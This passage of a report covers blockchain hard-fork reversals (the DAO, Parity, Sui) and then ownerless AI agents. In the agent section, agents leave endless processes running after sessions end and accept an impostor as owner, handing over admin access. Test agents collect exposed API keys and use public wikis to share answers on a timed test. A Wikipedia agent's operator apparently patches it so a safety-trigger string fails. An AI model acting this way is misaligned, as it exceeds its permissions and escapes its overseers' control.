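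The same warning applied to two other privacy services, Railgun and Privacy Pools, which held about $87 million and $9 million. Tornado Cash held about $491 million. Giving up control of it had protected users from dishonest or pressured developers, but it also means nobody can replace the faulty part. The foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money over the following weeks, without rushing. If a depositor has died without passing on the secret number, their money will stay in the pools.

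## Why Ethereum reversed the DAO theft but not the Parity wallet freeze

Nobody can repair a contract like Tornado Cash's pools from the inside, but the people who run a blockchain can override it with a hard fork. A hard fork can change any balance or any contract's code if enough of them install the new software. Ethereum's users did this in July 2016 to take back money stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. Less than two years later, they declined to release about 514,000 ether that a stranger had frozen by deleting a single contract, although that repair would have been technically simpler.

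### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Investors bought its tokens with ether and were meant to vote on which projects to pay for, without a manager. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* puts the amount raised at about 11.5 million ether, which was then worth about $150 million and made up around 14 percent of all ether.

An investor could leave the fund through a "split" function, which paid the investor's share into a new fund called a child DAO. The function made the payment before it updated the record of what the investor was owed. On Ethereum, paying a contract can run that contract's code, so an attacker could write a contract that called the split function again each time it was paid.

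Suppose the fund's record showed that it owed the attacker 100 ether. The fund would send 100, the attacker's contract would call the split function again before the fund set the record to zero, and the fund would send another 100. Thirty rounds would yield 3,000 ether. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used this method to move about 3.6 million ether into a child DAO. According to the security company WithSecure (2016), one of The DAO's creators had written five days earlier about the same kind of bug in a similar system and said that The DAO was not at risk.

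The fund's own rules then delayed the attacker. On the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that nobody could withdraw from the new child DAO for about 27 days. After that, the attacker would still have had to wait for a voting period to end. The stolen ether therefore stayed in a known place for weeks while people argued about what to do.

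A group of volunteers, some of them Ethereum developers, used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether, roughly 70 percent of the money, out of the fund before the attacker could take it. They could have attacked the child DAO in the same way, but the attacker could have done the same to them. According to BitMEX, the two sides might have gone on splitting forever, leaving the money stuck.

### The abandoned soft fork

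Developers first tried a soft fork, a milder change than a hard fork. At the time, miners' computers assembled Ethereum transactions into blocks. In a soft fork, a majority of miners agree to reject some transactions that the existing rules allow, and other users don't have to install anything. Here the miners would have rejected any transaction that moved ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, which would have frozen the stolen money without returning it.

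*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners would vote by changing the gas limit, which caps the total computation in each block. Miners can move the limit slightly with every block they make. Supporters' software would lower it from its current 4.7 million, while opponents' software would hold it up. If the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, every miner with the new software would start blocking withdrawals from the DAO. Miners who had not updated counted as opponents, even if they had never heard of the vote.

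Two days before the soft fork was due to start, the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) described how anyone could use it to clog the network. A miner can't always tell whether a transaction will involve The DAO without running it. An attacker could send a transaction that did a million steps of pointless arithmetic before calling The DAO. The miner would do all the work, discover the transaction was forbidden and discard it without collecting a fee. The attacker could also offer a very high fee, which they would never have to pay, so that miners picked these transactions first. The likely result was a long run of nearly empty blocks.

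Searching transactions for The DAO's address would not have solved this, because an attacker can disguise the address and no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. A follow-up post, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), pointed out that the same weakness affects any attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when they run.

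Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, advised miners to vote against the soft fork until someone found a better solution. He saw no urgency because, as far as the developers knew, nobody could withdraw money from the affected funds before 14 July. The developers abandoned the soft fork.

### The coin vote and the hard fork

The remaining options were a hard fork or doing nothing. In *To fork or not to fork*, posted on the Ethereum Foundation's blog on 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that time was short. A coin vote would therefore determine whether Geth, the foundation's program for running a node, adopted the fork by default.

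People voted by sending an empty transaction from their account to one address for yes or another for no. Votes were weighted by balance, so an account holding $100 counted a hundred times as much as one holding $1, according to a reader's comment under AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016). Accounts holding about 87 percent of the ether in the vote were in favour. But the vote covered only about 4.5 million ether, or 5.5 percent of the total, and many of the voters probably had money in The DAO.

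The vote wasn't binding, since anyone could change the setting, but it decided the default for people who didn't. Miners also had a reason to follow each other, so not all of those who joined the fork were in favour of it. At ethpool, a group of miners who shared their earnings, 65 percent of the vote was against supporting the fork. The pool supported it anyway, because the other large pools were doing so and its miners could have lost their income by working on the losing side.

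The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. Developers had already chosen a list of more than 100 accounts, including The DAO and its children. At the start of that block, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts into a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) calls this an "irregular state change" because it edited balances directly and left the rules for running contracts unchanged. All the attacker's transactions remain on the blockchain.

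Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners were working on the new version. The total far exceeds the theft because it includes the money that the volunteers had taken for safekeeping. By November 2017, investors had collected about 97 percent of the refunds. ValueTheMarkets' *Remembering The DAO Hack* reports that about 75,000 unclaimed ether became a fund for Ethereum security projects in early 2026. By then it was worth nearly $220 million, more than The DAO had raised in total.

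### Ethereum Classic

People who opposed the fork could keep running the old rules, and Geth included a setting for doing so. Their version of the blockchain became known as Ethereum Classic. It shares Ethereum's history up to the fork, so anyone who owned ten ether before the fork had ten coins on each chain after it. A payment signed for one chain could also be valid on the other, and Buterin warned people using both to guard against someone copying their payments from one chain to the other.

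An exchange listed the Classic coin within days, and its price soon reached a third of ether's. The hard fork gave the investors their ether back, but the attacker still had the stolen coins on the Classic chain, whose users had rejected the fork. In late 2017, BitMEX valued the 3.36 million coins the attacker had not yet moved at $58 million, slightly more than the whole theft had been worth on the day it happened.

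The investors did even better, because they could collect a full refund on Ethereum and also claim a share of the Classic coins that the volunteers had saved.

The smaller chain was easier to attack. According to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), in 2020 it suffered three "51 percent attacks", in which someone gains more than half of the mining power and can rewrite recent transactions.

### How one user froze 587 wallets

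Parity Technologies, founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, wrote a popular wallet contract that could require several owners to approve a payment. To avoid storing the same long code hundreds of times, Parity made each wallet a short contract that held its own ether and list of owners but forwarded calls to a shared library containing the main code. The library's address was fixed in every wallet, so owners could not switch to a different library.

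Palladino (2017) reported that a thief took 153,037 ether from three Parity wallets on 19 July 2017, before the freeze. Parity then issued a new version of the library, but nobody ran the setup function on the library itself. Running setup again on a finished wallet did nothing, because the wallet already had owners. But the library was also a contract, and it had no owners, so the first person to call its setup function directly would become its owner.

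A GitHub user pointed this out in August and recommended that Parity run the function, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated the advice as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update.

On 6 November, before that update arrived, a user called devops199 ran the function, became the library's owner and triggered its self-destruct function, which at the time still erased a contract's code. According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted by Sophos, this affected 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. The user said it was an accident. Neither the wallets' owners nor devops199 could spend the ether.

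The wallets still exist and accept calls. When an owner tries to make a payment, the wallet forwards the request to the library's address, but there is no code there, so nothing happens. These wallets are almost the reverse of an abandoned program, because many of their owners are present and hold valid keys but the code the wallets relied on is gone.

More than half of the frozen money apparently belonged to Polkadot, another of Wood's ventures. A CoinDesk article copied by cryptonewz (2017) reported that the project had $98 million in frozen ether, or roughly 300,000 ether at that week's prices.

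### Three proposals to release the money

In 2016 Buterin suggested EIP-156, a way to recover ether from common kinds of stuck account. In December 2017 a Parity employee, Afri Schoedon, extended it to the frozen wallets under the username 5chdn. In his draft, *EIP-156* (5chdn, 2017), he stated that he had no money in any locked account and was working in his own time. Another developer objected that the draft would add temporary rules to every node's software, when a one-time list of corrections would do the same job. Schoedon closed the draft in February 2018, partly because it combined four quite different kinds of loss.

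He closed it in favour of *EIP-867* (Phifer, Levy and Youngblom, 2018), which proposed a standard form for requesting a rescue but no particular rescue. Applicants would have to supply a script that anyone could run to reproduce the exact list of corrections. Nodes would accept corrections that either moved ether between accounts or stored code at an address. As an example of a good request, *EIP-867* described 328 people who had sent 501 ether to an address that a company had published by mistake.

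Phifer and colleagues wanted to cover only cases in which nobody directly affected disputed the right outcome. The Parity freeze could plausibly have met that standard. The DAO rescue would have met it less easily, because the attacker stood to lose 3.6 million ether.

CoinDesk's *Ethereum Developer Resigns as Code Editor Citing Legal Concerns* (2018) reports that Yoichi Hirai, an editor who checked draft proposals before publication, first blocked the proposal and then resigned. He was worried about a Japanese law against unlawfully creating data to interfere with someone else's affairs. It isn't clear that a court would have applied the law to an editor, but a hard fork needs named people to write and approve it, and they may be held personally responsible. The proposal is now marked "stagnant".

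In April 2018 Schoedon proposed the narrowest version. His *EIP-999* would have put a copy of the library, with the ownership flaw removed, back at its old address. Ether would have moved only when the wallets' owners chose to spend it.

A website that displays Ethereum data held a week-long coin vote, which Schoedon said he did not endorse. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million*, 55 percent of the ether voted was against, 39.4 percent in favour and 5.6 percent neutral. *Ethereum. News. The Final Parity Vote Results Are In*, a repost of a news report, gives about 2.2 million ether against and 1.5 million in favour.

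Only 639 votes were cast, averaging more than 6,000 ether each, so a few rich holders could have changed the result. Turnout was about 4 percent of all ether, slightly lower than in the DAO vote.

Parity did not intend to split Ethereum over the frozen funds, according to Brave New Coin. Even so, cryptonewz's *Unresolved Ethereum Governance Debate* reports that the repair proposal's status changed to "accepted" that July. Schoedon explained that nobody had technically objected to it at a developers' meeting in April. The change revived the protests, and no Ethereum upgrade has included the repair.

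### The arguments for and against

Supporters could point out that the repair would not have taken ether from anyone. In CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, the developer Johnson gave three conditions for helping people recover lost money: the cost should be low compared with the sum, the owner should be unambiguous, and the money should be definitively locked. He thought the Parity freeze met all three.

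A commenter in the *EIP-867* discussion who had opposed the DAO fork but had come to support recoveries argued that people used "immutability" too loosely. In the commenter's view, a blockchain guarantees that nobody can secretly alter its past, and an openly announced correction in a new block leaves that past unchanged. This is right about the history of transactions, but someone who puts money in a contract cares more about what the contract will do in the future, which a correction can change.

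Opponents worried most about who would decide which losses to reverse. One commenter on *EIP-999* wrote that Parity might be a good actor, but that anyone with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake has an enormous incentive to bribe developers and the press. Other people had lost ether through typing errors or faulty software and had been waiting longer, with no company to write a proposal for them. A general procedure would have been fairer to them, but developers would have had to judge a queue of claims. Schoedon noticed that some opponents of the general procedure said rescues should be rare exceptions, while some opponents of the single rescue said everyone should be able to apply.

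Another objection was that a rescue would reward carelessness, since Parity had failed to act on a warning. But most of the 587 wallets belonged to people who had only chosen a well-known product. The objection applies better to the largest owner, which shared a founder with Parity.

One opponent in the *EIP-999* thread argued that a rescue would also cost every other holder money. If the market treats the frozen ether as gone, the remaining ether is worth slightly more, and releasing the frozen ether would reverse that gain. The frozen sum was about 0.5 percent of the supply, so someone with 10 ether would lose at most the value of 0.05 ether. That loss is small, and arguably the holder had no claim to the windfall in the first place. The fear of favouritism is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on whether this rescue was fair.

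### Which differences explain the outcome

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity wallets, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ether | About 14% in the fund, 4.4% stolen | About 0.5% |
| Deadline | A few weeks | None |
| Cause | Theft | Destruction of a shared library, reportedly by accident |
| Who gained from the loss | The attacker | Nobody directly |
| Who would gain from a reversal | Investors with about 23,000 accounts | Owners of 587 wallets, one with over half the money |
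| Earlier failures | Creators had dismissed a similar bug | Theft in July, unheeded warning in August |
| Change needed | Empty more than 100 accounts into a refund contract | Put code back at one address |
| Risk of a split | Possible but untested | Known from Ethereum Classic |
| Coin vote | 87% for, 5.5% turnout | 55% against, 4% turnout |

Technical difficulty can't explain why Ethereum reversed the DAO theft but not the Parity freeze, because the Parity repair was the easier of the two. Earlier failures don't explain it well either, since people had warning signs in both cases, though Parity probably lost some sympathy because the freeze was its second failure in four months.

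Theft alone does not explain why Ethereum reversed the DAO loss, because it let other thefts stand. Nobody reversed the theft of 153,037 ether from Parity's wallets in July 2017. In February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, including about 400,000 ether. A few prominent people called for Ethereum to undo that theft, but developers rejected the idea. In both cases the thieves could move the money immediately. Once stolen ether has passed through exchanges to buyers who know nothing about the theft, a fork can't recover it without taking it from them. The DAO's waiting period prevented this by keeping the attacker's ether separate from everyone else's.

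Parity's frozen ether was just as easy to separate, since it couldn't move at all, so ease of separation can't fully explain why only the DAO theft was reversed. The deadline may be another reason. In 2016, delay would have let the attacker get away with the money, and Wilcke gave the shortage of time as a reason for deciding quickly. In 2018, the frozen ether would still be there a year later, so anyone with doubts could ask for more discussion without losing anything.

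The size of the loss also affects whether a fork is worth the risk to other users. Suppose a fork has a one-in-ten chance of splitting the network, and a split would reduce ether's total value by 5 percent. The expected loss is then 0.5 percent of that value, about as much as the Parity repair would have released. The DAO theft took almost nine times that share. These odds are invented, but by 2018 voters had already seen the network split, and another opponent in the *EIP-999* thread promised to maintain an unforked Ethereum if the repair went ahead.

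The deadline, the size of the loss and the lack of experience with a split all favoured action in 2016, but none of these applied by 2018. Two cases are too few to tell which mattered most. Opinion may also have hardened against intervention. In a poll about three years after the DAO fork, reported by The Defiant, almost 14,600 people answered a question about how much ether would have to be at stake for them to support another such fork. Some 63 percent chose "intervention is never ok". However, people who answer online polls may not resemble the people who run nodes, and it is easier to oppose intervention when the loss is hypothetical.

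### A new attempt in 2026

Some owners of the frozen wallets formed a group in 2024, and in November 2025 they backed a plan to compensate owners from voluntary donations. *EIP-XXXX*, another proposal to restore the library, which was online by May 2026, would do so under a general rule that names no address. The rule would cover a shared library if an outsider destroyed it through a flaw in its access controls and left funded wallets unable to work.

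The rule is less general than it looks. Its conditions describe Parity's library very closely, and no new library can be lost in this way because Ethereum no longer lets established contracts erase their code.

The proposal also requires consent from the frozen wallets' owners, which can be obtained in two ways. In the first, owners of at least half the affected ether must agree, and those who object must together own less than a tenth. Polkadot's share alone could meet the requirement for agreement. In the second, owners of 30 percent of the affected ether must respond, with at least 83 percent of the responding ether in favour, so the owners of about 128,000 ether could be enough. Owners of frozen wallets were never likely to be the main opponents. The people who voted no in 2018 mostly held other ether, and they have no say under these thresholds, although enough of them would still have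 to install the software.

The post argues that Ethereum must decide on a rescue before it starts removing long-unused data from its nodes, because the frozen wallets would be among the first to go. But the expiry schemes under discussion would let people restore removed data, so a later rescue might still be possible with an extra step.

One person who replied predicted that developers would give the repair little attention because it would set a precedent. The same person suggested avoiding a fork by creating a new contract at the library's old address. Ethereum derives a new contract's address from a formula, and one of the inputs can be any number, so a computer could try numbers until one produced the right address. With 2^160 possible addresses, the search would take about 5 × 10^25 years on average at a million billion tries per second. Several weeks after posting, the author was still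 asking for substantive comments.

### Reversals on smaller networks

Two newer blockchains intervened much faster in 2025. Both rely on validators, who put up a deposit (a stake) and vote on which transactions to accept.

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators froze the other $162 million or so by ignoring transactions from the attacker's two addresses. A week later, validators with about 91 percent of the stake voted for a software change that moved the frozen money, without the attacker's signature, to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company.

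Sui's freeze succeeded where Ethereum's soft fork had failed partly because the Sui attacker held the money in ordinary accounts. Validators only had to check who had sent a transaction, which takes almost no computation. The DAO's ether was in contracts that a transaction could reach through any other contract, so a miner had to run the transaction to find out whether it reached them.

Berachain, another small network, went further and stopped completely. On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Balancer, an exchange program, and took more than $100 million across several blockchains. Berachain's main exchange used Balancer's code, so validators halted the network while developers prepared an emergency hard fork. The halt gave the developers time, but recovery still depended on the operator of a trading bot, who held about $12.8 million of the stolen money and agreed to return it.

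Having fewer validators makes this kind of response quicker because the people involved can coordinate directly. Sui had a little over 100 validators. Ethereum has about a million, but each represents a separate deposit and one company can run thousands, so a better measure is how many independent people have to agree. By that measure, Ethereum was fairly concentrated in 2016, when a handful of large mining pools could decide the outcome. It was also fairly concentrated in 2018, but the Parity repair still failed.

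The voting rules may matter as much as the numbers. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can freeze an account by withholding approval, and those with more than two-thirds can reverse a theft. The remaining minority can't continue under the old rules, because it can't reach two-thirds by itself. It would have to write new software and start its own network, whereas Ethereum's dissenting miners in 2016 only had to switch on one setting in the new software and keep mining. A reversal on Sui is thus much less likely to leave a rival chain on which the thief keeps the money.

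Even on a small network, outsiders can block a reversal. In December 2025 an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and took about $3.9 million. Validators stopped the network, and the foundation behind it proposed erasing several hours of transactions. Companies that move money between Flow and other blockchains objected because they had already paid out on those blockchains for some of the transfers to be erased. Within days the foundation dropped the plan and targeted only the counterfeit tokens.

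## AI agents found running without an owner

One administrator can usually stop an AI agent if they know that it exists and where it runs, whereas undoing a theft on a blockchain requires many people to agree. By December 2026, several groups had looked for agents that nobody was in charge of. In the cases that outsiders can check most easily, the owner was still around. The evidence is weaker for agents whose owners were less involved, partly because an owner who has left can't publish the agent's logs.

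### Endless jobs in a laboratory

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six AI agents and trying to make them fail (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging services. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own rented virtual machine that ran day and night. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change or stop it.

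OpenClaw can start an agent without human involvement. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs doing, the agent gives a fixed reply that OpenClaw hides. An agent can also have scheduled jobs. If an owner died, OpenClaw would go on prompting the agent for as long as someone paid for the machine and the model.

The agents mostly asked for instructions, even when their owners had told them to work alone. Their scheduled jobs often failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. The endless jobs came from requests by people who did not own the agents.

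One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch for the file going out of date. Ash wrote two scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

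Simple scripts like these don't need a language model once they are running. If Ash's owner had cancelled access to the model that evening, Ash would have stopped working, but the scripts would probably have continued until someone ended them or the machine restarted. During the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some agents also left programs running after their sessions ended.

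In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The two agents ended up designing a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Accounts differ on how long this exchange lasted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the study's February text, reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word pieces a language model processes), and that the owner eventually intervened. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a paper from May 2026, repeats the nine-day figure. But according to the study's website, which links to the raw logs, the exchange lasted about one hour on 8 February and the agents stopped their own relay jobs.

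The shorter time is more believable because readers can check it against the logs. The token count also seems low for nine days. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, it comes to about 200 words an hour from two agents that were meant to answer every message. If the website is right, the best-known example of agents running unattended ended within an hour, without anyone having to notice it. Shapira and colleagues give no running time for Ash's two scripts or for Flux's checking job, which also had no end condition.

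An agent without an owner may still take orders from other people. The agents in the study carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. In another test, a researcher used the name of the agent Ash's owner as a display name and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and settings files, and handed over administrative access.

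The real owner was still there to deal with such problems. When a researcher pressed Ash for over an hour to leave its chat server, the owner ended the dispute with one message telling Ash it could stay. If he had been dead, nobody would have had the authority to do this, and the impostor might have become the agent's operator in practice.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether such failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, so an agent set up more cautiously may be less exposed.

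### TomWikiAssist

The following month, Wikipedia's editors dealt with an agent whose operator they didn't know. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account with that name began editing in the first week of March 2026. It worked on topics such as AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. The volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

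The account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, and added a notice to its user page. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write new articles from scratch, even when the use is disclosed. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in systems based on Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked the account.

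Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what it was for, in case it was still active. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered a day later. Its long reply included the full name of its supposed operator, which nobody had yet asked for.

The name was of limited use to the editors because the agent could have made it up, and spreading it might have broken Wikipedia's strict rules against revealing users' identities. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent posted a complaint that accused an editor of harassment and described questions about its operator as an attack on a private person. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to the talk page as well.

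The editor accused in the complaint looked through the agent's public code history on GitHub to find out why the string had failed the second time. The history contained evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The Wikipedian wrote to someone believed to be the operator but had received no reply when it published its account.

TomWikiAssist had therefore probably not been abandoned. Its operator seems to have repaired it within days, and if the operator had been gone, the string would probably have worked again. Yapperbot, by contrast, had a known operator who never answered.

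After it was blocked, the agent published its version of events on a blog hosted by GitHub and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It isn't clear whether the operator had asked for these posts.

Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One editor replied that this made no difference, because Wikipedia would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. That is true when deciding whether to block the account, but the question matters when using the case as evidence about unsupervised AI, because a person might have written some of the posts.

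On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account stopped responding, and Wikipedia blocked it. Editors would have had difficulty telling whether the operator had abandoned it or decided to give up.

### Agent posts on little-used websites

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to exchange answers on a timed test. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the posts. In this case the wiki was abandoned, rather than the agents.

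Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar posts elsewhere. It searched for the odd names the agents had given themselves and for phrases they reused. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belonged to, soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

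*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They collected API keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get public crime figures from an FBI website.

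The volunteers could read the posts but usually couldn't tell who had been running the agents, and most of the additional sites had not been traced to any company. Most finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the material. At that time OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Nolan reports that researchers thought the newly found agents came from a different group than those that attacked Hugging Face, because the new ones had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from a closed test environment.

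An agent whose operator hasn't been identified may still have one. Agents trying to answer questions in a timed test presumably had someone running the test, even if that person wasn't watching the wiki. A post also stays online after its author stops, so finding one in September doesn't mean the agent was still running. A search for known names and phrases will mostly find agents that resemble the ones already discovered, and could easily miss an abandoned agent that writes differently.

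The chemistry wiki shows that agents can be active for months without public attention. Their edits began in May, and the volunteers publicised them only in September. If one of those agents had lost its operator in June, the posts would not have revealed it.

### When an employee leaves

Companies are the most likely place to find agents that have really lost their owners, because employees regularly leave. Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that reads customer records every morning and drafts emails to people who haven't replied. When she resigns, the company closes her account.

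When an employee leaves a company, what happens to her agent depends on its credentials. If it relies on her work account for access, it may stop at once. It can keep running if it uses a connection shared by her team, or an API key from another company's service, because closing her work account doesn't necessarily cancel the key. *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running* (Dodds, 2026) describes both outcomes. The article appeared on the blog of Kody, a product that stores credentials for agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but the login of Yapperbot, a Wikipedia bot, also kept working after its operator, Naypta, left.

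Nudge Security, which sells software for finding the online tools a company's employees use, published figures in November 2026 based on activity in its customers' systems. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44 percent had more than ten. The agents were spread over 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had agents on at least two.

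Seven agents are few enough to check by hand, but software that monitors the company's computers misses them because they run on the platform's own machines. They also often use their creator's API key or OAuth grant, the permission an employee gives by clicking "allow". A grant stays in place until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

The company's logs record the agent's actions under the sales manager's name, so nobody can easily tell her actions from the agent's while she still works there. After she leaves, any new entry under her name is a sign that something of hers is still running.

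Nudge Security's figures cover only its own customers. They show that the conditions for abandoned agents are common, but none of them is a count of agents whose creators have left.

### Dormant agents that still have access

The closest figure to a count of neglected agents comes from Arrakis Security, a company that sells security for AI agents. Hackread published the company's press release, *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), on 21 October. According to *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks and measured how long ago each had last run.

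For every 1,000 switched-on agents that Arrakis examined, about 760 had not run for 60 days, and 440 of those had not run for 180 days. The report is evidence of unused access, but it does not show that three-quarters of agents work unsupervised.

Not all the idle agents have been forgotten. One that prepares a report every three months has been idle for more than 60 days during about a third of each cycle, but it should never reach 180 days. The 44 percent figure is therefore a better guide to neglect. It uses almost the same period as Koomey and Taylor's definition of a comatose server. An idle agent may cost its owner much less than an idle server, though, so the owner would have even less reason to look for it.

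Someone other than its owner can restart a dormant agent. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 190 in the example of 1,000, had an unsigned webhook that outsiders could use to start them. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and an unsigned one doesn't verify who sent the request. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent, which would then have all the access its stored credentials allowed. The danger is similar to that of PlugX's old control address, except that the program is the company's own.

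Arrakis also found that 19 percent of agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' settings. These are the agents most likely to outlast their owners by years. Arrakis's finding that 70 percent of agents had at least one connection to a sensitive service is less informative, because its list of sensitive services included language models and marketing platforms. An agent might qualify just by using an outside model.

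Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said that nobody removes unused agents "because in most companies nobody owns it". He may be right, but the figures measure when agents last ran and don't show how many had an owner. They also don't show how many of the roughly 240 agents that had run in the past 60 days were working for someone who had left. That number would matter most for a comparison with Yapperbot.

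### What companies say in surveys

Surveys give higher but vaguer numbers. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, announced that 82 percent of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems, 65 percent had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year, and only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey.

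The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January. Of the organisations that reported incidents, 61 percent (about 40 percent of the whole sample) said data had been exposed. These incidents involved AI agents in general, so they can't be attributed to agents without owners.

The 82 percent is hard to interpret. Respondents may be reporting unknown agents that someone found or ones they only suspect exist, and a company may have given an agent an owner the same day it was found. The question about retirement is easier to answer, since a security manager should know whether the company has a procedure for it. According to Token Security (2026), 68 percent of organisations regularly reviewed permissions and 52 percent had a process for creating agents. Companies were more than twice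 as likely to have a process for creating agents as for retiring them. Token Security benefits from that finding, though Matt Waite's course on making bots had the same gap.

### Microsoft's search for missing owners

Microsoft has published a search that security staff can run to find agents whose owners have gone. A copy of it, *A365 AI Agents*, includes the full code. The search compares a company's register of agents with its list of employee accounts:

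1. It takes the latest record of each agent in the register and drops any agent that the company has blocked.
2. It reads the account number of the agent's first listed owner.
3. It keeps the agent if that account isn't on the list of enabled accounts, which means that the company has disabled or removed it.
4. It reports the agent along with the available names of its owner, creator and developer.

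The recommended response is to assign a new owner or retire the agent. Unlike Google's tool for unattended projects, Microsoft's search doesn't check for recent use, so it lists dormant agents together with agents that send emails every day.

The code can also miss agents without an owner and flag agents that still have one. An agent with no recorded owner never appears, because the search skips records in which that field is empty. An agent with two owners appears if the first has left, even if the second looks after it every day. The search could miss someone who left recently, because the list of enabled accounts includes older records, which may still mark that person's account as enabled. The search can find an agent built on another company's platform only if the agent is in Microsoft's register.

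Some results will be false alarms. The page mentions employees temporarily removed during a reorganisation and test agents with a placeholder owner.

Microsoft's search shows that a company can look for abandoned agents with a few lines of code, at least if it keeps a register of its agents. The published version contains no results, so it doesn't show how many abandoned agents there are. Adding the date of each agent's last run would help a company tell which agents are still active and which are able to run but haven't done so recently.

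### Cases nobody has documented

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent that kept working for years after its operator died, but there has hardly been time for one to do so. An agent started during the *Agents of Chaos* experiment would have been only ten months old in December 2026, while Yapperbot ran for years without Naypta. Since few AI agents are that old, the lack of cases is weak evidence about how long they can last.

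There is also no public count of active agents without an owner, and no confirmed case of an agent arranging its own payments after its operator stopped paying. A company that found a former employee's agent still running would have little reason to announce it. It would probably revoke the agent's keys or assign the agent to someone else, and the only record would be a log entry under the former employee's name.

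## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

There are no long-abandoned agents to study, so forecasts about them must rely partly on older programs. Jonathan Zittrain drew on several such programs in his Atlantic article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024), and in the interview that followed.

### Zittrain's case for controlling agents

Zittrain worried partly because people can start an agent and forget it. Someone who pays for a service every month has to keep deciding whether to continue, and the payments lead back to them if something goes wrong. Prepayment removes that check, because a person could buy ten years of computing at once, or fund a blockchain program the way people endow a cemetery plot, and then stop paying attention to it. In one of his examples, someone spends $500 on a bot that harasses an enemy wherever the enemy appears online, and the bot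 continues after its buyer has forgotten the grudge.

A recurring task may be even easier to forget when an agent sets it up. The tide job's operator at least had to learn where cron keeps its instructions, but a user who asks an agent for a recurring task never has to learn where it runs, as tianpan.co's engineering blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) points out. If the agent asks when the task should end, the user will probably say to leave it running.

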